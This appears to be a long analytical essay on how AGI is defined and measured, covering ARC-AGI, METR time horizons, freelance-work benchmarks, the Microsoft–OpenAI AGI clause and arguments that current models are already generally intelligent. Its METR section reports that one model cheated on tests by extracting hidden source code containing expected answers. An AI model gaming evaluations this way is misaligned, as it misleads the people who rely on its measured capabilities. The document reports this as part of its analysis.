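Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, each with a "before" and an "after". The test taker works out the rule that turns the first into the second, then gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require no language or specialist facts, only ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who took the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

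For years, making language models larger barely raised their scores. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the tested version on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which exist to teach the format. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5%, according to *Results* by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started to run the tests.

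ARC-AGI-2 came out in early 2025 with the same format but more complex rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The winner of that year's contest, which strictly limits computing power, scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not subject to the contest's limits, scored 95.8%.

Some of this skill may have come from training on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of bare numbers, and its reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that the private puzzles resembled the public ones closely enough for practice to help, though they could not tell how much. The private puzzles still had new rules, so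 memorising the public answers would not have been enough to solve them.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels of a game build on earlier ones.

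The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs, because each action is a small amount of experience. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median person who completed that level. ARC-AGI-3 therefore comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions, which counted only correct answers.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from 458 members of the public who played in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. ARC Prize describes the test as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two participants completed each game. The published figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The median also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so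 100% represents a successful player rather than an average one.

Leading AI models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it, or mistook a game for Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. It had completed a level without learning the game, which illustrates Chollet's distinction between skill and learning.

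The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 97% in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

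| Model | Release (2026) | Standard harness | Best score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games.

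People are still much cheaper than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $171 per game, since it used unpublished games and there are at most 110 of them. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, mostly for their time, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Chollet treats efficiency in computation and energy as separate from his main definition of intelligence, so the cost doesn't lower a system's score on that definition.

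### The harness dispute

With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the conversation when it gets long. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The model had scored 13% on the public games before OpenAI enabled the two settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standardised approach for official scores so that comparisons are fair.

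The two harnesses suit different questions. For comparing companies' models, it makes sense to give them all the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models had used different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

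The adapter seems to be a fairer test of whether a system can learn a game as a person does. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a test that erased everything except their notes would underestimate their ability. The adapter also contains no information about the games and relies on general features that any developer can use. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort, so better memory improved the score more than extra reasoning did in this test.

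ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which provides all the necessary information. This is a reasonable requirement for a robust system, but it does not follow from the definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

Zeng and colleagues built a custom harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model's parameters. But Zeng and colleagues knew what the games were like when they designed it, so in Chollet's terms they supplied some of the prior knowledge. They also reran games with a first score below 80 and kept the higher score. Sol's 95% is therefore weaker evidence about the model than Astra's 99.9%.

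### From fast learning to general intelligence

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people did. To conclude that it is an AGI, one also has to assume that the action count captures all the relevant experience and that the result extends to other skills.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The action count covers only experience within a game, whereas Chollet's formula also divides by what the system knew beforehand. Astra's training may have included similar games, because 25 of them have been public since March, but OpenAI discloses too little to tell. Human players also bring prior knowledge, from evolution, childhood and perhaps years of video games. Nobody has measured how much prior knowledge Astra or the human players have, so the 96% figure shows only that Astra needs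 little *new* experience.

Even so, the unpublished games have their own rules, and a program that only looked up the most similar stored situation would be very unlikely to complete all of them in half the usual number of actions. The result is strong evidence against the view that deep learning models can generalise only to situations very close to their training data.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, citing the limits of its test. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal. Real work is often open-ended, and it can be unclear what would count as success. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. After Astra's result, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", while OpenAI drew a bolder conclusion.

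Astra picks up the rules through in-context learning and notes, while its parameters stay the same. This counts as learning under Chollet's definition, which is about how much skill a system gains from its experience and does not specify where the system keeps that skill. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that also learns in this sense. Its agents write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, and it scored 76% on the public leaderboard without training any parameters on the test games.

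A more serious problem is how long the learning lasts. ARC Prize uses "continual learning" to mean carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. The score doesn't show whether playing 50 games makes the 51st easier, or whether the system could still play the first one a month later. Human players had 90 minutes for about nine games, but "any skill a human can" acquire includes surgery and fluent Japanese, which take people years to learn. Good notes might or might not be enough for a system to learn such skills. In July, Epoch AI found that models hardly improved over repeated plays of a complex board game, which suggests that notes were not enough then, though the finding predates Astra.

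ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that the best models can learn small, self-contained systems of rules as efficiently as people, but very weak evidence about skills that take months to build.

### Replacing the test

ARC-AGI has had three versions in seven years, and a fourth is on the way. To critics, this looks like moving the goalposts. In 2019, Chollet discussed an older form of this complaint, the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an achievement as intelligent once a machine manages it. He replied that skill at a task, such as chess, never demonstrated intelligence in a machine unless the task was itself to learn new skills across a broad range.

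That reply works for chess but not so well for ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed to measure the acquisition of new skills. ARC Prize answers that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so each version has to use tasks where that gap still exists. Chollet also said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". By that standard, a new version doesn't change the goal, which was always to reach the point where nobody can create such tasks.

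There is some evidence that the new versions of ARC-AGI measure something the earlier ones did not. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Its first two scores were therefore not enough to infer a general ability to learn.

The stopping rule has weaknesses, though. Designers look for tasks that current AI fails, and they could keep finding a few odd ones long after AI had overtaken people at nearly everything else. The tasks also seem to be getting harder for ordinary people. Two people got almost everything right on the first version, while most attempts at the third version's public games ended before the last level. The conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is what one would expect if tasks that people find easy and AI fails were becoming hard to find.

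ARC Prize has also treated low scores as more informative than high ones. When it released its data on human players, at a time when AI still did badly, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A low score can rule out AGI, so a high score must be some evidence for it, though not proof, because learning such games is only one of the things an AGI must be able to do.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. This could be an important ability to measure. But if ordinary people can't do the tasks either, a low score would not show a gap between AI and ordinary human intelligence, and Chollet's rule would no longer apply.

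### Generality and the choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more formal version of Chollet's point that generality needs a range of tasks. He argues that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until one specifies a set of tasks, how much each counts, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. The two environments from Legg and Hutter's measure show why the weights must be specified. With weights of 1/2 and 1/8, the specialist beats the all-rounder by 0.50 to 0.375. When the same two agents are compared with equal weights of 1/2, the all-rounder wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

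Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Suppose the definition requires success on 95% of tasks and a system succeeds on exactly 95%. Replacing one task in a thousand with a task the system fails may then disqualify it. This is correct, but it applies to any pass mark. The average ability that the label is meant to describe barely changes, because if scores run from 0 to 1, moving 0.1% of the weight to other tasks can change the average by at most 0.001.

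No computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Similar limits apply to almost any question about how programs behave, yet engineers still learn a lot from testing them. In practice, a claim that a system is general should come with a list of tasks and their weights. ARC Prize avoids the need for weights by requiring that a system be able to acquire "any skill a human can", but no finite set of games can test every such skill.

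## General intelligence as the ability to do human work

One way to choose the tasks and weights for judging generality is to use the work people pay for. That work is enormously varied, and its prices roughly indicate how much each task matters. Several definitions of AGI therefore set a threshold of performance at human work, regardless of how the machine learns.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used looser wordings. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans" without mentioning work.

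The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A program that outperformed people at all of those jobs and no others would fall short of "most" whether measured by jobs or by wages, but would easily qualify if physical work didn't count. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

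"Valuable" is also hard to define. Measuring value by wages leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduce a benchmark covering fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and law. They deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance, and consider it a mistake to base such a test on shares of GDP. The best model scored 12% on the benchmark. Prices also change as AI improves. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will make up a smaller share of spending, and the remaining valuable work will increasingly be work that AI can't do. A definition based on current prices could therefore become harder to meet as AI advances, unless it fixes the list of work at a particular date.

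A sensible definition of "autonomous" allows a system to ask for help. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who was changing careers wanted a job-hunting website. The previous model worked silently for 13 minutes and delivered one. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into, as a good freelancer would.

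Finally, the charter uses the plural "systems". If a group of models can meet the definition jointly, a thousand narrow programs could meet it even though none of them is general. It seems reasonable to count a group only if it takes on a job as one worker would, dividing and checking the work itself. If a person has to choose the right program for each task, much of the generality comes from that person.

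### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
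| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

To count as general at a given performance level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, so a model that only gives advice could still be an expert AGI.

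"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so to reach the second level, "competent", an AGI has to match the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation. Nobody can do that across most kinds of mental work, so a machine could be more versatile than any human and still be at the "emerging" level.

The scheme also doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system needs to count as general, or how to establish the human benchmarks, as Scientific American points out. Morris agreed that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research".

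DeepMind's framework of March 2026 partly fills this gap. According to Huxiu, it divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers compare a model with ordinary people on each faculty, producing a profile instead of a single level. DeepMind found current models better than most people at mathematics and factual recall, but worse at learning from new experience and reading social situations. It also offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties that most lacked them. The framework resembles the ten-part score of Hendrycks and colleagues, and moves DeepMind towards measuring abilities rather than jobs.

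### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing the charter's definition. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

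In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, an increase from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean about 99 successes instead of 6.

Even the highest score is below half, and the projects are easier to automate than much other work because they are self-contained and digital and involve no client meetings. A tie with the freelancer also counts as a success, whereas the charter requires AI to outperform people. But the comparison is with a specialist a client chose for that job, and few people could complete both the architecture and the animation projects, so a typical adult would score far below 41.3%.

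Ordinary office work still seems difficult for AI models too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the difficulty of tasks AI can do by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AI agents usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon is not a measure of how long they run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

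METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which makes b about 0.6. The curve then gives it a 33% chance on a 40-hour task and 95% on a 5-minute one. An employer who needs work to be right 95% of the time would therefore get very little use out of the 12-hour figure.

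The table gives values from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model (2026, except Opus 4.5) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
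| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% reliability but behind it at 80%, so the ranking can depend on how often the work has to succeed. The intervals are wide because only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

Cheating then made the measurements harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

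METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. This is faster than at least one METR researcher expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest tasks models could finish at the end of the year would take a person about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

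The trend appears more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

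It's also difficult to tell from these horizons whether a model can do "most economically valuable work". METR compares models with skilled people who are new to the project, like a recent hire, and expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran alone. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in four months.

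### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage made a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus doubted that AI would manage eight of the following ten tasks, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, thought it would:

1. Follow a new film, and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without inventing facts.
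4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

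Brundage gave odds of 10 to 1, staking $20,000 against $2,000 for charity. At those odds, he needs at least a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average.

Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so an AI that managed all the others would complete only seven and fail. Almost every human would fail too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by citing these tasks in September 2026, after he had helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult. The accusation is unfair about the timing, because the bet predates that definition. But the two standards differ greatly, and failing the bet is poor evidence that a machine lacks human-level general intelligence.

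According to a post in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when OpenAI released Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The bet still has a year to run, and the last task now looks closest to being achieved. Anthropic has reported a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the task covers any proof, not just this one. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth task, but its games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

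### One model, many tests

Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra that he personally thought "we're there". Neither defined AGI. In response, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI.

Proposed tests of general intelligence have little in common. Alan Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's 2005 employment test measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably, which makes it a forerunner of OpenAI's definition.

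Astra's results vary just as much. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some tests, including Turing's, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on some other tests. The Society also warned against crediting one model with another's work. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the company's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and verified the proof.

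The AGI Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Without one, people who agreed on everything Astra can do could still disagree about whether it is an AGI, if one required coffee-making and another only conversation. Huxiu's commentator is therefore wrong to take the disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived, on the grounds that its arrival would end the argument.

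### The AGI clause

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed $13 billion by 2023, in return for exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and a share of its revenue. According to Huxiu, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology under the contract if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The contract didn't define AGI, so the 2023 deal added a second trigger, which was a system able to generate around $100 billion in profits.

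Profit is a poor measure of general ability, although accountants can check it. A narrow system that designed one extremely successful drug might make the required profit, while an AGI that its owner gave away for free would not.

Leaving the decision to OpenAI's board created another problem, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, though the panel would still have needed a definition. In a joint statement in February 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

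Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger with dates. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* says that Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but that the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. These payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. In September, Brockman confirmed that the term AGI was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and called it more of a spiritual concept.

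The companies may have had other commercial reasons for the change, but it spared them the legal dispute that the old contract would have caused over whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's leaders gave conflicting answers within ten days around Astra's release: Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was not quite at AGI, the chief research officer put it 80% of the way there, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

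### Economic effect and intelligence

Critics object that definitions like OpenAI's measure economic usefulness rather than intelligence. In 1800, roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed. Machines now outperform people at most of that work, and some steer themselves, but a combine harvester is not generally intelligent. A bright ten-year-old has general intelligence but outperforms adults at almost no paid work. Similarly, the psychologist Gary Lupyan argues in Scientific American that schoolchildren can now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach a few centuries ago, because societies know more and teach different things, not necessarily because today's children are more intelligent.

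Defenders can reply that most people need to predict what a machine can do. A government preparing for unemployment has to know which jobs AI can take over, however the AI works internally. For similarly practical reasons, Morris and her colleagues chose to classify systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Measures of learning can't replace measures of work. GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than most people, yet it matched the freelancers on only about a fifth of their projects.

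The reply gives a good reason to measure work, but not to call the result intelligence. It also supports measuring ability more than setting a threshold. Whether firms replace staff depends on prices, laws and trust as well as on what AI can do, and a score passing 50% has no particular effect on the labour market. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects in 13 months is more useful for planning than a verdict on whether AGI has arrived.

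## The case that current models already have general intelligence

The best model now matches hired specialists on two-fifths of freelance projects. Few people could do that, yet most of us assume that people have general intelligence. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that critics demand more of machines than of people, and that language models already have general intelligence.

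### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They called the model an early and still incomplete version of AGI, and Krakauer credits the paper with making the claim of general intelligence explicit. Their evidence was that GPT-4 could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In one test, they asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and the result was crude but recognisable. When they deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to put it back, it placed the horn on the head. The tests were informal, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Sceptics replied with Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

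Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, went further later that year in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compare the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. They argue that language models are general in five ways: their topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and "instructability", meaning that they can take on a task from a description or a few examples.

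This argument depends mainly on instructability. Engineers have to foresee the task of a narrow system, whereas in-context learning extends a model's range to "anything that can be described". Language can describe an unlimited number of tasks, so a model that has mastered language can attempt an unlimited number. It may still fail at many of them, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes. They claim competence only for information tasks that people can do, that fit into ordinary language, and that have a measurable result. Their essay is therefore a good argument that models can attempt a wide range of tasks, but a weaker one that they perform them well.

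### The argument of Chen and colleagues

The fullest version of the case is Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an opinion article that *Nature* published in February 2026. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. General intelligence is breadth with sufficient depth: real competence, not just superficial engagement, in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.
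2. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour, and the same standard should apply to machines.
3. Current language models show that behaviour, both in conversation and at expert level.
4. The best explanation of the behaviour is that the models have general intelligence.

If all four are true, current models probably have general intelligence.

In their first premise, Chen and colleagues leave out several common requirements for general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, they do not require a machine to be free of errors, master every subject, think as people do, or surpass them. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but consider it clear that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They mention the view that general intelligence does not exist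 even in people, but set it aside.

For the third premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require the third because hardly any humans reach it.

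### The Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides the main evidence for the conversational tier. (Benjamin Bergen, who co-wrote this paper, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) In the paper's version of Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator then decides which one is the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing.

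In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each participant was the interrogator in four rounds and the human witness in four others. The researchers told some models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

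| System | Persona? | Judged human by undergraduates | Judged human by online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games. The basic result was the same in a second experiment with longer games of 15 minutes, where interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games and ELIZA in only 17%.

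These percentages are a poor measure of intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, though a few lines of instructions can hardly have made the model twice as intelligent. GPT-4o can write working programs, yet it did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's sentences into questions. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They cited style more than any other kind of reason for their verdicts, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Benjamin Bergen himself says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

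Jones and Bergen add that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. That seems right, and it makes this test much harder than earlier ones in which a judge talked to one partner at a time. The study is good evidence that models can hold a convincing conversation, but the third premise depends mainly on the expert tier.

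### Whether the definition changes along the way

Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They dismiss the requirement of a body as anthropocentric, arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds the charge of anthropocentrism puzzling, since their own definition refers to what humans can do. He also replies that the alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition, because it would lack some human abilities, such as motor control.

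This disagreement depends on whether moving a body is a cognitive task. If it isn't, the definition is consistent, and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks too. Hawking's case is a good reason to separate movement from intelligence. But Will Conner, another contributor to the discussion, points out that Hawking did have a body. The more serious objection, he says, is that an intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. The *Nature* article barely addresses this objection. Agents are a better reply to it than Hawking's case, because the harness returns the result of every action and the model can change its plan, although their surroundings are software.

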